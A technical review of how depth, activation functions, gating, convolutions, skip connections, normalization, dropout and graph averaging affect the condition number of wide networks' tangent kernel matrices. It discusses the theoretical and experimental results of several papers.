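Hayou and colleagues concluded that the kernel matrix becomes degenerate with depth in both the ordered and chaotic phases, but their conclusion for the chaotic phase overlooks the growing diagonal. Their proposition bounds the difference between the kernel and a constant by e^(−γL) for some γ > 0, but only for pairs of inputs whose first-layer correlation is at most 1 − ε, for some fixed ε > 0. An input paired with itself has correlation 1, so the bound does not cover the diagonal. The proposition agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that the off-diagonal entries converge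 exponentially to a constant.

The later paper by Hayou and colleagues repeats the proposition with the same restriction. However, its theorem for the edge of chaos treats the diagonal separately and so obtains the ratios 1/3 and 1/4. Its result on the kernel's spectrum covers the ordered phase and the edge of chaos but not the chaotic phase.

The experiments do not settle the dispute either, because those in the later paper cover only the ordered phase and the edge of chaos. Hayou and colleagues trained linearized networks on CIFAR-10. At depth 3, fully connected ReLU and tanh networks initialized in either regime reached about 48 percent test accuracy. At depth 30, they still reached 48 percent at the edge of chaos but failed in the ordered phase, as expected from the growth of κ.

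At depth 300, training also failed at the edge of chaos. A growing condition number is an unlikely cause, since κ tends to a finite limit at the edge of chaos. But λ_max grows about tenfold between depths 30 and 300, so a learning rate that works at depth 30 may be too high at depth 300. The networks may also have fitted the training images but predicted badly on new ones, and test accuracy alone is not enough to tell.

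### Tests with exact kernels and trained networks

Xiao and colleagues checked the limits by computing the exact limiting kernel of erf networks on 12 and 20 random inputs. In the chaotic phase, κ fell to 1. In the ordered phase, it grew at the predicted rate. At the edge of chaos, it approached (n + 2)/2, which is 7 for 12 inputs and 11 for 20.

They also plotted the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the second largest at the edge of chaos. This ratio converged to the same value as κ, so the second-largest and smallest eigenvalues become equal. The spectrum therefore approaches one large eigenvalue and n − 1 equal ones, as the formula for κ assumes. However, because the test used only a few random inputs, it cannot show how much very similar inputs would delay this convergence.

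Xiao and colleagues tested trained networks using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a grid of 20 weight variances by 20 depths. The networks were finite-width convolutional networks with a final layer that reads each image position separately. At large depth, the kernel of such a network is almost the same as that of a fully connected one. They trained each network by stochastic gradient descent on batches of 256 images, with a learning rate of 0.1 × 2/λ_max.

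Deep in the chaotic phase, every configuration reached 100 percent training accuracy, but test accuracy was only about 10 percent, no better than random guessing among ten classes. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, but test accuracy was higher than in the chaotic phase. The depth at which training began to fail followed the scale ξ₁.

The size of κ explains this pattern in training accuracy. At a learning rate of 0.2/λ_max, full-batch gradient descent in the kernel regime reduces the slowest error component to 1 percent in about 21 steps if κ is 1. It needs about 11,500 steps if κ is 501, the limit for 1,000 inputs and a smooth activation at the edge of chaos, and about 23 million if κ is a million. Training on batches changes the exact numbers, and a network can classify an image correctly before its error is that small. But in the ordered phase κ grows exponentially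 with depth, so adding a few layers can make a trainable network impossible to train in a realistic number of steps.

The deep chaotic networks in the grid fitted every training image but performed poorly on new data, so they would have looked untrainable if Xiao and colleagues had recorded only test accuracy. They repeated the experiment with fully connected networks and 16,000 training images. They also used the kernel to compute the test accuracy of infinitely wide convolutional networks over a grid of the same size. The depth at which test accuracy dropped followed ξ₁ in the ordered phase and a different scale, −1/ln(χ(c*)/χ₁), in the chaotic phase.

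## How the activation function changes the condition number

The activation function affects both the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. It determines how far apart the parameter gradients of similar inputs are, which limits the smallest eigenvalue, and how much the gradients at all inputs have in common, which raises the largest. A change that improves one can make the other worse.

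The table compares four activations in infinitely wide networks that have no biases and whose weight variance keeps the signal size constant from layer to layer. The values come from the kernel recursion. The two similar inputs are the pair from the earlier examples, about 3° apart, and L is the depth.

| Activation | κ, 20 perpendicular inputs, L = 2 | κ, inputs 3° apart, L = 2 | κ, inputs 3° apart, L = 10 | κ, inputs 3° apart, L = 100 |
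|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear network) | 1 | 1,380 | 1,380 | 1,380 |
| ReLU | 4.8 | 199 | 26 | 3.7 |
| Absolute value | 10.3 | 107 | 14 | 2.6 |
| ReLU shifted to mean zero | 1 | 167 | 6.3 | 1.0 |

### Linear networks as a baseline

Without biases, the kernel matrix of a linear network is a multiple of the inner-product matrix G, whose entries are xᵢ·xⱼ, so its condition number κ equals that of G at every depth. κ is about 4/θ² for two inputs of equal length at a small angle θ, and infinite if there are more inputs than input dimensions. Liu and Hui use the linear network as a control. It has the same layers and random weights as the ReLU network, so any difference in κ comes from the activation.

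### Why ReLU separates the gradients of similar inputs

ReLU brings the inputs themselves closer together. If θₗ is the angle between the representations of two inputs in layer l, the next layer has

cos θₗ₊₁ = (1 − θₗ/π) cos θₗ + (1/π) sin θₗ,

and this angle is always smaller than θₗ unless θₗ is zero. The angle between the parameter gradients can nevertheless be much larger than the angle between the inputs.

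A ReLU neuron passes gradients back only when it is active. For two inputs separated by a small angle θ, the neuron is active for exactly one of them with probability θ/π, and the weights below it then receive a gradient through it from only that input. This lowers the cosine between the two inputs' gradients by an amount proportional to θ, while the cosine between the inputs is only about θ²/2 below 1.

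Each ReLU layer between a weight and the output multiplies the overlap by about 1 − θ/π. Averaging over all the layers of weights gives the model gradient angle γ that Liu and Hui derive for small θ:

cos γ ≈ (1 − (L − 1)θ/(2π)) cos θ.

When θ is small compared with 1/L, γ is therefore about √((L − 1)θ/π), and the condition number of the pair is about

κ ≈ 4π/((L − 1)θ).

As the angle θ between two inputs shrinks, the condition number κ grows like 1/θ² for the linear network but only like 1/θ for the ReLU network. For inputs 3° apart, the ReLU network's gradients are about 8° apart at depth 2 and about 22° apart at depth 10.

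For data sets of any size, Liu and Hui compare κ for G with κ for the kernel matrix of a two-layer network with only its first layer trained. The kernel matrix has entries (xᵢ·xⱼ)(1 − θᵢⱼ/π), so it is the entry-by-entry product of G and a positive semidefinite matrix with ones on the diagonal. By Schur's inequality, its smallest eigenvalue is at least as large as G's, and the matching inequality shows that its largest eigenvalue is no larger than G's. Its κ is therefore no larger than G's. Liu and Hui state that κ is strictly smaller, but perpendicular inputs of equal length are an exception, because both matrices are then multiples of the identity.

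Training both layers adds the covariance matrix K to the kernel matrix, and the condition number κ can then be larger with ReLU than in the linear network. ReLU outputs are never negative, so even perpendicular inputs have a positive covariance after one layer. With 20 perpendicular inputs, κ is 1 in the linear network and 4.8 in the two-layer ReLU network. Whether ReLU improves conditioning therefore depends on the data, although Liu and colleagues present the improvement as a general effect of the nonlinearity. ReLU helps when the data contain close pairs or more inputs than dimensions, and most large data sets have both.

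### Measurements on images and speech

Liu and Hui measured κ at initialization on five data sets: 2,000 random points in five dimensions, three sets of images (MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN), and 50,000 frames of speech from Librispeech. They used networks with up to 10 hidden layers of 512 neurons and averaged the results over five random initializations. On every data set, the ReLU networks had a smaller κ than linear networks of the same depth, and their κ fell steadily with depth. The smallest gradient angle between any two inputs was also larger in the ReLU networks.

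The size of the advantage over linear networks means little for some of these data sets. The random points lie in five dimensions, so their inner-product matrix has rank 5 and the linear network's true κ is infinite. It is also infinite for the speech data, which has 50,000 frames of only 768 numbers each. Any finite κ computed in these cases reflects rounding error. This problem does not affect the decline of κ with depth in the ReLU networks.

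They then trained ReLU networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers on MNIST, FashionMNIST and the speech data. They used the cross-entropy loss, batches of 500 examples and the best learning rate from a grid search for each task. Training ran for 500 epochs (passes through the data) on the images and 2,000 on the speech. On all three data sets, deeper networks reduced the training loss faster.

This agrees with the decline in κ. However, a deeper network also has more parameters, and the kernel of a network of width 512 can change considerably over hundreds of epochs. The result also covers only moderate depths. In the infinite-width theory, κ for very deep ReLU networks levels off at (n + 3)/3, so adding layers eventually stops helping.

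### From ReLU to the absolute value

ReLU belongs to a family of activations made of two straight lines that meet at zero,

φ(s) = as + b|s|.

The activation function has slope a + b for positive s and a − b for negative s. Setting b = 0 gives a linear network, a = b = ½ gives ReLU, and a = 0 gives the absolute value. A leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative s, lies between the linear and ReLU cases. Without biases, all of these networks are at the edge of chaos when σ_w² = 1/(a² + b²).

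Terjék and González-Sánchez show that a single number determines how fast depth changes the kernel of such a network:

Δ = b²/(a² + b²).

When the activation is φ(s) = a·s + b|s|, Δ is 0 for a linear network, ½ for ReLU and 1 for the absolute value. The linear part a·s is odd and b|s| is even, so their product averages to zero when the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero. The map from one layer's correlation to the next is therefore a weighted average of the linear network's map, which leaves correlations unchanged, and the absolute value's map, with weights 1 − Δ and Δ.

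For two inputs at an angle θ in some layer, the factor in the kernel recursion is

χ = 1 − 2Δθ/π,

and for small θ the angle in the next layer is about θ − 2Δθ²/(3π). After many layers, θₗ is about 3π/(2Δl), which makes χ about 1 − 3/l. The number Δ has cancelled, so every activation in this family with Δ above zero has the same limit for κ as ReLU, and only the speed of approach differs.

Terjék and González-Sánchez measure this speed with w = 1/sin(θ/2), a quantity that becomes large as two inputs become alike. It grows by about 4Δ/(3π) per layer, plus smaller corrections whose sum grows logarithmically with depth. For inputs of length 1, the off-diagonal kernel entry at large depth is approximately

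3πw/(16Δ) − 1/8.

The growth of w over L layers contributes about L/4 to this entry, and the initial value of w adds a term that depends on how similar the two inputs were. This extra term is unimportant only when L is well above 3π/(2Δθ), where θ is the initial angle. For the inputs 3° apart, 3π/(2Δθ) is about 175 layers with ReLU and 88 with the absolute value. Terjék and González-Sánchez conclude that the absolute value gives the best conditioning in this family at a given depth.

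That conclusion applies to deep networks as they approach the limit. In shallow networks, the absolute value can give a larger condition number than ReLU because its outputs have an even larger common part. After one layer, the outputs for two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 2/π (about 0.64) with the absolute value and 0.32 with ReLU. With 20 perpendicular inputs and a depth of 2, κ is 10.3 for the absolute value and 4.8 for ReLU.

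A network with absolute value activations and no biases also gives the same output for x and −x at every depth, so a single pair of opposite inputs makes the kernel matrix singular. Terjék and González-Sánchez exclude this case from their spectral bounds by assuming that no two inputs are parallel.

### Removing the mean

Changing Δ leaves the common part of the activations in place. A simple shift removes it. Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale (2020), in *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks*, study activations that have been normalized in the following sense: for a standard normal variable z,

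E[φ(z)] = 0 and E[φ(z)²] = 1.

Almost any activation can be shifted by a constant and rescaled so that its output has mean 0 and variance 1 when its input is a standard Gaussian. Consider networks with such an activation, no biases, a weight variance of 1 and inputs of length 1, scaled so that every weighted sum has variance 1. As depth increases, the condition number κ of the kernel matrix provably converges to 1 exponentially fast, provided the activation is not linear and no two inputs are identical or opposite.

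In the Hermite expansion φ(z) = Σₖ aₖhₖ(z), the coefficient a₀ is the mean, so it is zero, and the squares of the others add up to 1. If two inputs have correlation c in one layer, their correlation in the next is

C(c) = a₁²c + a₂²c² + a₃²c³ + …

Agarwal and colleagues define the coefficient of nonlinearity as μ = 1 − a₁², the share of the activation's variance that does not come from its linear part. Since every power of c after the first is at most c² in absolute value,

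|C(c)| ≤ (1 − μ)|c| + μc².

For positive c, this inequality implies that 1 − C(c) is at least (1 − c)(1 + μc). As long as the correlation between two inputs is above ½, each layer therefore multiplies the gap between the correlation and 1 by at least 1 + μ/2. Once the correlation is below ½, each layer multiplies the correlation by at most 1 − μ/2, so the correlation tends to zero. The absolute values of negative correlations obey the same bounds.

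If every correlation in the data is initially between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ, bringing them all within ½ of zero takes at most about

ln(1/(2δ))/ln(1 + μ/2)

layers. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so very similar inputs do not need an enormous depth. The bound also does not require the data to be well-conditioned at the start. The raw inner-product matrix can even be singular.

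As correlations shrink, the covariance matrix K becomes better conditioned. A similar bound holds for the kernel matrix Θ when all layers are trained. The diagonal entries of Θ are all equal, and its off-diagonal entries become exponentially small relative to the diagonal entries.

### How this fits the phases

A normalized nonlinear activation always puts the network in the chaotic phase. The factor χ₁ is the slope of the correlation map at c = 1, and differentiating the series gives

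χ₁ = Σₖ k aₖ² = 1 + Σₖ (k − 1)aₖ² ≥ 1 + μ.

The sum starts at k = 1 because the mean is zero. An activation with a nonzero mean also has a term a₀² in its variance, and this term does not contribute to the slope. This is why ReLU can have χ₁ = 1 despite being nonlinear.

Here the limiting correlation c* is zero, so the off-diagonal kernel entries tend to zero instead of a positive constant. The condition number κ therefore tends to 1, as Xiao and colleagues found for the chaotic phase. Their analysis describes correlations already close to their limit, whereas the inequality above applies from the first layer onwards.

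Three normalized activations show how much χ₁ can vary:

| Normalized activation | μ | χ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with its corner at 0 | 0.267 | 1.467 |
| erf | 0.086 | 1.226 |
| ReLU with its corner at −1.5975 | 0.016 | 1.042 |

For the ordinary ReLU, the shift is 0.399, the average of its output. Subtracting it lowers the mean square of the output from 0.5 to 0.341, so the weight variance has to rise from 2 to 2.93 to keep the signal at the same size. The activation's slopes do not change, so χ₁ rises from 1 to 1.467.

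*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with a natural choice of hyperparameters, wide untrained networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs at different inputs exactly when the activation is nonlinear and has mean zero under the standard normal distribution. Tanh meets this condition, while ReLU and its smooth relative GeLU meet it only when shifted to have mean zero.

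Agarwal and colleagues show that gradient descent reaches an error ε in order ln(1/ε) steps, independent of the separation δ, if the activation is smooth and bounded with bounded derivatives, the depth is of order ln(n/δ)/μ, and the network is wide enough. An earlier theorem for ReLU networks needs a number of steps polynomial in both the depth and 1/δ. Both results are upper bounds, so their difference does not directly measure how much faster a normalized network trains. The guarantee also counts steps without accounting for their size, and when χ₁ is above 1, the highest usable learning rate falls exponentially with depth.

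### Experiments with a normalized ReLU

Agarwal and colleagues tested normalization with an activation they call NormReLU,

φ(z) = 1.05 · [max(z + 1.5975, 0) − 1.6209].

This is the last activation in the table above. Its corner is placed so that the activation has the same scaling factor as SeLU, an existing activation designed to keep signals at a stable size.

NormReLU was compared with two common methods that normalize signals while the network runs. Batch normalization rescales each neuron's values to mean zero and variance one across a batch of examples. Layer normalization does the same across the neurons of a layer for each example. If batch normalization follows each activation, it cancels any shift or rescaling of the activation, so these changes don't affect the network's output. NormReLU is meant to provide the same benefit through the activation alone.

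The first comparison used fully connected networks with 32 and 64 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The 32-layer networks had 3,000 neurons per hidden layer. With the best learning rate for each method, the NormReLU networks fitted the training images much faster than networks with either form of normalization and reached higher test accuracy.

The networks without batch or layer normalization needed learning rates of only about 10⁻⁵ to train stably, while those with it tolerated much larger ones. The growth of the kernel in the chaotic phase explains little of this difference, because with χ₁ = 1.042 the diagonal kernel entries at depth 32 are only about twice as large as at the edge of chaos.

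In a second set of experiments, NormReLU replaced batch normalization in residual networks, which are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers. The two versions had similar test accuracy with 32 layers, and NormReLU was slightly more accurate with 110. At 110 layers, NormReLU with ordinary random weights also performed about as well as ordinary ReLU with Fixup, which adjusts the initial weights so that residual networks can train without normalization.

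These results show that NormReLU is a practical activation, but they are weak evidence that it works because κ is close to 1. A standard normal input falls on the linear part of NormReLU 94.5 percent of the time, which is why μ is only 0.016. For this μ and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the theorem about κ gives a guarantee only beyond about 2,900 layers. Over 32 layers, the gap between a high correlation and 1 grows by a factor of at most 3.7, so very similar images remain similar.

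### Matching the activation to the depth

NormReLU is one example of a more general choice about how nonlinear to make the activation. A strongly nonlinear activation changes the kernel quickly, which improves κ but also removes information about which inputs were similar. In a deep network, weakening the nonlinearity of each layer can keep the total effect moderate.

The calculation is simple for activation functions of the form φ(s) = as + b|s|. If Δ stays fixed, the correlation between any two inputs tends to 1 with depth. If Δ is proportional to 1/L, each of the L layers changes the correlation by an amount of order 1/L, so the total change stays bounded at any depth.

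At depth 100, Δ = 0.01 corresponds to a leaky ReLU whose slope for negative inputs is 0.82 instead of zero. Two perpendicular inputs then have a correlation of about 0.42 at the output. With ordinary ReLU, their correlation would be 0.996, so the untrained network would give them almost the same output.

The weaker nonlinearity has a cost in conditioning. For a close pair, the general form of the estimate above is

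κ ≈ 2π/(Δ(L − 1)θ),

so κ depends on the product of Δ and L. The inputs 3° apart have a κ of about 108 in the 100-layer leaky network but only 3.7 in the 100-layer ReLU network. A network with moderate correlations at its output does not necessarily have the lowest condition number.

Two methods for training very deep networks without normalization or skip connections adjust activations in this way. Tailored rectifiers, which Zhang, Botev and Martens proposed in 2022, are leaky ReLUs whose slope for negative inputs is set according to the network's depth, so that two perpendicular inputs reach a chosen correlation at the output. Deep kernel shaping, which Martens and colleagues introduced in 2021, shifts and rescales smooth activations. It also gives the activation a mean of zero, as Agarwal and colleagues do, but it limits the slope of the correlation map for the whole network. In a plain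 network that slope is χ₁ᴸ, so χ₁ has to approach 1 as the network gets deeper.

### Gated linear units

Many large language models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, use a different kind of nonlinearity. A gated linear unit (GLU) computes two weighted sums of its input, applies an activation to one of them and multiplies the results. A two-layer network of N such units has the output

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ (pⱼ·x) φ(wⱼ·x),

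up to a scale factor. With φ = ReLU, the unit is called ReGLU. The language models above use SwiGLU, in which φ is a smooth function similar to ReLU.

Write g = x·x′/d for the scaled inner product of two inputs. In the scaling used for the kernel recursion, and apart from constant factors, a two-layer network without a gate has the kernel

E[φ(u)φ(v)] + g E[φ′(u)φ′(v)].

The first term comes from the output weights and the second from the first-layer weights. Adding the gate multiplies both terms by g, because the average product of pⱼ·x and pⱼ·x′ is proportional to g. Training the gate weights pⱼ adds a third term, g E[φ(u)φ(v)]. The gated kernel is therefore g times the sum of the original kernel and one extra copy of its first term.

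Lyu and colleagues initialize the output weights with variance 1/N and the other weights with variance 1/d. When N is much larger than d, the contribution from training the output weights dominates both kernels, and the extra term becomes negligible. The gated kernel matrix is then approximately the original matrix multiplied entry by entry by the matrix of the values g.

If all inputs have squared length d, this second matrix has ones on its diagonal. The two inequalities that apply to ReLU then show that the multiplication cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue or raise the largest, so it cannot increase κ. For each pair of inputs, it multiplies the cosine of the angle between their model gradients by the cosine of the angle between the inputs themselves.

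This multiplication helps most with dissimilar inputs. For perpendicular inputs, it makes the off-diagonal entries zero, and κ in the ReLU example falls from 4.8 to 1. For the inputs 3° apart, it changes the ratio of the entries only from 0.99 to 0.9886, and κ falls from 199 to about 174.

### How much the gate lowers the condition number

Lyu and colleagues estimate κ for ReLU and ReGLU when the inputs are independent standard Gaussian vectors and n is greater than d + 1. Without the gate, the largest eigenvalue is proportional to n, because the common part of the gradients contributes a nearly constant matrix. With the gate, this matrix is multiplied by the gate values g and becomes the inner-product matrix of the data. For Gaussian inputs, the largest eigenvalue of that matrix is about (1 + √(n/d))², which is of order n/d when n is large. The smallest eigenvalue has the same order of magnitude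 with and without the gate.

The gate therefore lowers κ by a factor of order d. In the main theorem of Lyu and colleagues, κ falls from order n/d to order n/d², but the detailed estimates in their appendix imply a fall from order n to order n/d. The appendix is right, because the main text multiplies an eigenvalue of dn by a coefficient of order N/d and writes the product as Nn/d instead of Nn. κ also cannot be of order n/d² for data sets with fewer than d² inputs, because it is never below 1.

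With d = 100 and n = 1,000 (so n/d² = 0.1) and a very wide network, the estimates in the appendix give a κ of about 1,760 for ReLU and 17 for ReGLU.

Lyu and colleagues computed κ numerically for Gaussian data of various dimensions and found close agreement with these estimates. An anonymous re-run of their code on 50 Gaussian samples, *Claim 1*, gave 40.29 for ReLU and 3.68 for ReGLU, which agrees in direction with the estimates but is only one small case. Lyu and colleagues also found that replacing the ordinary feed-forward layers with gated ones lowered κ in a vision transformer and in the language model GPT-2. The theory does not cover these networks, which are deep and contain attention layers.

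### Training speed and the generalization gap

Lyu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on Gaussian data and on MNIST. They found that the ungated network often reduced its loss faster at first, but the gated network later reached a lower loss. They saw the same pattern with smooth activations.

This pattern follows from the eigenvalues. The ungated network has a much larger λ_max, so at the same learning rate it removes the error along the top eigenvector sooner. The gated network has a larger λ_min, so it removes the slowest-decaying part of the error sooner. Lyu and colleagues prove that the crossing occurs on average for Gaussian inputs, under a condition on the labels and with at least 300 inputs in at least 5 dimensions.

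Comparing the networks at equal learning rates leaves out most of the predicted gain. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the gate raises λ_min by a factor of only about 1.8 but lowers λ_max by a factor of about 56. The gated network benefits from the lower λ_max only if it trains with a correspondingly larger learning rate. The training curves therefore confirm the gate's effect on the shape of the spectrum but do not test the full reduction in κ.

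A network that trains faster could still make worse predictions on new data. To check this, Lyu and colleagues compared gated and ungated networks that had reached the same training loss. They measured the generalization gap, which is the loss on new data minus the training loss, in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and in GPT-2 trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Gated and ungated networks had nearly the same gap at each level of training loss, and the difference was not statistically significant. Switching the image classifiers from stochastic gradient descent to AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, changed the gap much more than adding the gate did.

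## Convolutional, residual and graph networks

Most practical networks add something to the plain stack of layers, such as convolutions, skip connections, normalization or, for data on a graph, averaging over neighbours. Each addition changes the kernel recursion. In a deep network with diagonal kernel entries a and off-diagonal entries b,

κ = 1 + nb/(a − b),

so what matters is how an addition changes the gap a − b relative to b.

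### Convolutions and pooling

A convolutional layer computes each weighted sum from a small window of positions in an image and uses the same weights at every position. Its kernel has an entry for every pair of positions, α in image x and α′ in image x′. The recursion is the same as for fully connected layers, except that each layer also averages the entries over the window, shifting α and α′ together.

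Xiao and colleagues split the kernel's deviation from its deep limit into spatial waves. The uniform wave evolves as in a fully connected network, and each layer multiplies every other wave by an additional factor below 1. For example, in a one-dimensional image with 32 positions, wrap-around edges and windows of width 3, this factor is 0.987 for the longest non-uniform wave, which therefore takes 54 layers to halve relative to the uniform wave.

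κ depends on how the network reads out its last convolutional layer. With flattening, every position has its own output weights, and the kernel is the average of the entries with α = α′. At large depth these entries equal a when the two images are the same and b when they are different, so κ is the same as in a fully connected network.

Average pooling instead averages the features over all d positions before the output layer, so the kernel is the average over all d² pairs of positions. Two different positions in the same image behave like two different inputs, and their entry is b. Only d of the pairs have α = α′, so the diagonal entries fall to b + (a − b)/d while the off-diagonal ones stay at b. The gap is d times smaller, and

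κ = 1 + dnb/(a − b).

At the edge of chaos with a smooth activation, the condition number κ approaches (nd + 2)/2 with pooling and (n + 2)/2 with flattening, where n is the number of images and d is the number of positions in each image. Xiao and colleagues confirmed this with exact kernels for 6-by-6 images, where d is 36. For 12 and 20 images, κ approached 217 and 361 with pooling, compared with 7 and 11 with flattening. For 1,000 images with the 32-by-32 positions of CIFAR-10, the formulas give about 512,000 with pooling and 501 with flattening.

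In the ordered phase, pooling also multiplies κ by about d. In the chaotic phase, κ still tends to 1, but it takes about ln d/ln χ₁ more layers to get as close as it would without pooling. For 32-by-32 images and χ₁ = 1.139, as in the earlier example, this is 53 more layers.

Hayou and colleagues extended their depth results to convolutional networks by assuming that the first-layer covariance of two images is the same for every pair of positions. For an image paired with itself, this implies that the features are identical at every position. Averaging them by pooling then leaves κ unchanged, so these results don't show the effect of pooling on κ.

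### Skip connections

A residual network adds the output of each layer to its input instead of replacing the input. With ReLU and no biases, block l computes

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (σ_w/√N) Wₗ φ(hₗ₋₁),

and the limiting kernel follows

Θₗ = (1 + σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)]) Θₗ₋₁ + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)].

The 1 in the first factor comes from the skip connection, which passes gradients back unchanged.

Let s = σ_w²/2. Each residual block multiplies the variance of the signal by 1 + s, so the diagonal kernel entries grow like L(1 + s)ᴸ. The angle between two inputs shrinks more slowly than in a plain network, because each block changes it by only a fraction s/(1 + s) of the change a plain ReLU layer makes. At σ_w² = 2, two residual blocks change the angle about as much as one plain layer.

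The deep limit is still that of a plain ReLU network. After l blocks the angle is about 3π(1 + s)/(sl), and the ratio of the recursion's factor to its value on the diagonal is 1 − 3/l. This ratio doesn't depend on s, so b/a tends to 1/4 and κ to (n + 3)/3. Xiao and colleagues derived this limit for σ_w² = 2 in a continuous version of the network with infinitely many tiny blocks, and concluded that skip connections don't alter the behaviour of κ.

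Hayou and colleagues instead measured how far the kernel, divided by its overall growth, is from its deep limit. For residual ReLU networks, this distance falls in proportion to log(L)/L at every weight variance. Plain networks approach their limit this slowly only at the edge of chaos, and exponentially fast in the ordered phase. Hayou and colleagues call the limit trivial because it no longer shows which inputs are similar, so approaching it slowly preserves information needed for predictions on new inputs. The limit's off-diagonal entries are still smaller than its diagonal ones, so it is invertible and has a finite κ, which measures how quickly the network can fit its training labels.

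Exponential growth of the kernel's entries is a separate problem. At σ_w² = 2 they roughly double with every block, so the highest usable learning rate halves. Hayou and colleagues reduce the growth by multiplying the output of block l by 1/√l, but the distance to the limit then falls only like 1/log(L). Hayou and colleagues write that the kernel grows like L^(1+s), but the recursion gives slower growth, Lˢ ln L, because the gradient with respect to the weights of block l also contains the factor 1/√l.

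Scaling the blocks makes a deep network behave like a shallow one. At σ_w² = 2, a thousand scaled blocks change the angle between inputs about as much as six plain layers do. This preserves similarities between inputs, so κ improves little with depth when the inputs are similar. For the pair about 3° apart, κ is about 35 after a thousand scaled blocks, compared with 1.8 in a plain ReLU network of depth 1,000.

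Hayou and colleagues computed the predictions of infinitely wide networks on 10,000 MNIST images by inverting the kernel matrix. At depth 30, the unscaled residual network did no better than random guessing, while the scaled one reached 97 percent test accuracy. The slow approach to the limit does not explain this failure, since a plain ReLU network of the same depth also reached 97 percent at the edge of chaos. Exploding entries do not fully explain it either, because the unscaled network also failed at a weight variance of 0.01, where each block multiplies the signal variance by only 1.005, ignoring biases. At depth 300 both versions failed, although ordinary finite networks of that depth trained with stochastic gradient descent reached over 98 percent.

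Scaling also helped ordinary training on CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs in 100 classes. In a 104-layer network, it raised test accuracy from 47.0 to 56.4 percent after 10 epochs and from 74.8 to 76.1 percent after 160. Hayou and colleagues leave open whether the kernel explains these gains.

### Layer and batch normalization

Xiao and colleagues also analysed a simplified form of layer normalization, which divides the output of each residual block by a constant so that the signal keeps its length. This removes the exponential growth but divides all kernel entries by the same number, so κ still tends to (n + 3)/3.

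Full layer normalization also subtracts the average over the neurons of a layer. In a wide network, this makes no difference to the weighted sums, because their average is already close to zero. Applied after ReLU, however, it removes the positive mean that all inputs share, which has the same effect on κ as shifting the activation to mean zero.

Batch normalization removes this common part too. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2020) proved in *MimicNorm* that in wide ReLU networks with batch normalization after every fully connected layer, χ₁ tends to 1/(1 − 1/π), or about 1.467. This is the same value as for ReLU shifted to mean zero, so κ again tends to 1 with depth.

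Fei and colleagues obtain the same χ₁ without using data statistics. They subtract the average from each neuron's incoming weights, which stops the common part of the ReLU outputs from reaching the next layer, and then enlarge the weights by a factor of about 1.2 to restore the size of the signal. In image classification networks, this change and a single batch normalization layer before the loss gave about the same accuracy as batch normalization throughout, with about 20 percent less memory.

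They also state that only the chaotic phase gives a linear convergence rate, meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. But in the kernel regime, any finite κ gives such a rate. The chaotic phase differs in that, once the network is deep enough, the factor doesn't worsen as the training set grows.

### Dropout before the output layer

Dropout keeps each neuron with probability p during training, sets the others to zero and divides the remaining values by p. Xiao and colleagues apply it to the last hidden layer. For two different inputs, a neuron is active in both cases with probability p², which cancels the division by p², so the off-diagonal entries stay the same. For an input paired with itself the probability is p, and the diagonal entry becomes

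a/p + (1 − 1/p)σ_b².

This amounts to adding (1/p − 1)(a − σ_b²) to every diagonal entry, which keeps a gap between a and b even when depth has made them equal. In the ordered phase, κ then tends to

1 + na/((1/p − 1)(a − σ_b²))

instead of growing without limit, where a is the limit without dropout. For the earlier ordered example and 1,000 inputs, this is about 5,200 if dropout keeps 80 percent of the neurons and 129,000 if it keeps 99 percent.

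The calculation uses the same random selection of neurons for both gradients on the diagonal, but in practice dropout draws a new selection at every step. Even for the same input, a neuron is active in two different steps with probability p², so the added term does not carry over between steps. The finite κ therefore applies to fitting each training input with a fixed selection of neurons. It does not imply that the full network, with all neurons active, fits the labels equally fast.

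### Averaging over neighbours in graph networks

In the graph convolutional networks that Huang and colleagues study, each round averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, then applies R fully connected layers. For two nodes u and u′, the averaging step replaces Θ(u, u′) with the average of Θ(v, v′), where v ranges over u and its neighbours and v′ over u′ and its neighbours.

This is a step of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. Two walkers start at u and u′, and in each round each walker moves to a random neighbour or stays put. If the graph is connected, the walkers' positions eventually no longer depend on where they started, so all entries of the kernel approach the same value. This includes the diagonal entries, because two walkers that start at the same node soon separate. At the edge of chaos, fully connected layers alone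 would keep the off-diagonal entries at a third or a quarter of the diagonal ones.

Huang and colleagues prove that for networks at the edge of chaos, the kernel matrix's entries after l rounds are all within Cαˡ of a common value that grows in proportion to l, where α is below 1. The matrix therefore approaches a singular matrix exponentially fast in depth, and its condition number κ grows exponentially. The second-largest eigenvalue of the Markov chain largely determines the rate.

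How much averaging slows training depends on the labels. In a ring of ten nodes whose initial features are perpendicular and equal in length, κ starts at 1. Without fully connected layers, four rounds of averaging raise it to about 15 million. Labels that alternate between 1 and −1 around the ring lie along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is 1/6,561 of the largest. At a learning rate of 1/λ_max, reducing their error to 1 percent of its initial value takes about 30,000 steps. If one half of the ring has the label 1 and the other −1, about 84 percent of the squared error lies along eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of 0.34 times the largest, and the same reduction in that part of the error takes only 12 steps. Linked nodes in real graphs often have the same label, so κ can greatly overstate the training time of a shallow graph network. With enough rounds, however, the eigenvalues for smooth labels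 also become small.

### Residual connections in graph networks

A residual connection can bypass the averaging step. Huang and colleagues model this by keeping a fraction δ of the old kernel and averaging the rest. If the Markov chain's second-largest eigenvalue was λ₂, it becomes

λ₂ + δ(1 − λ₂),

which is larger but still below 1. The entries approach each other more slowly, but still exponentially. A residual connection around the fully connected layers does not improve the bound on this rate at all. It only makes the common value of the entries grow exponentially.

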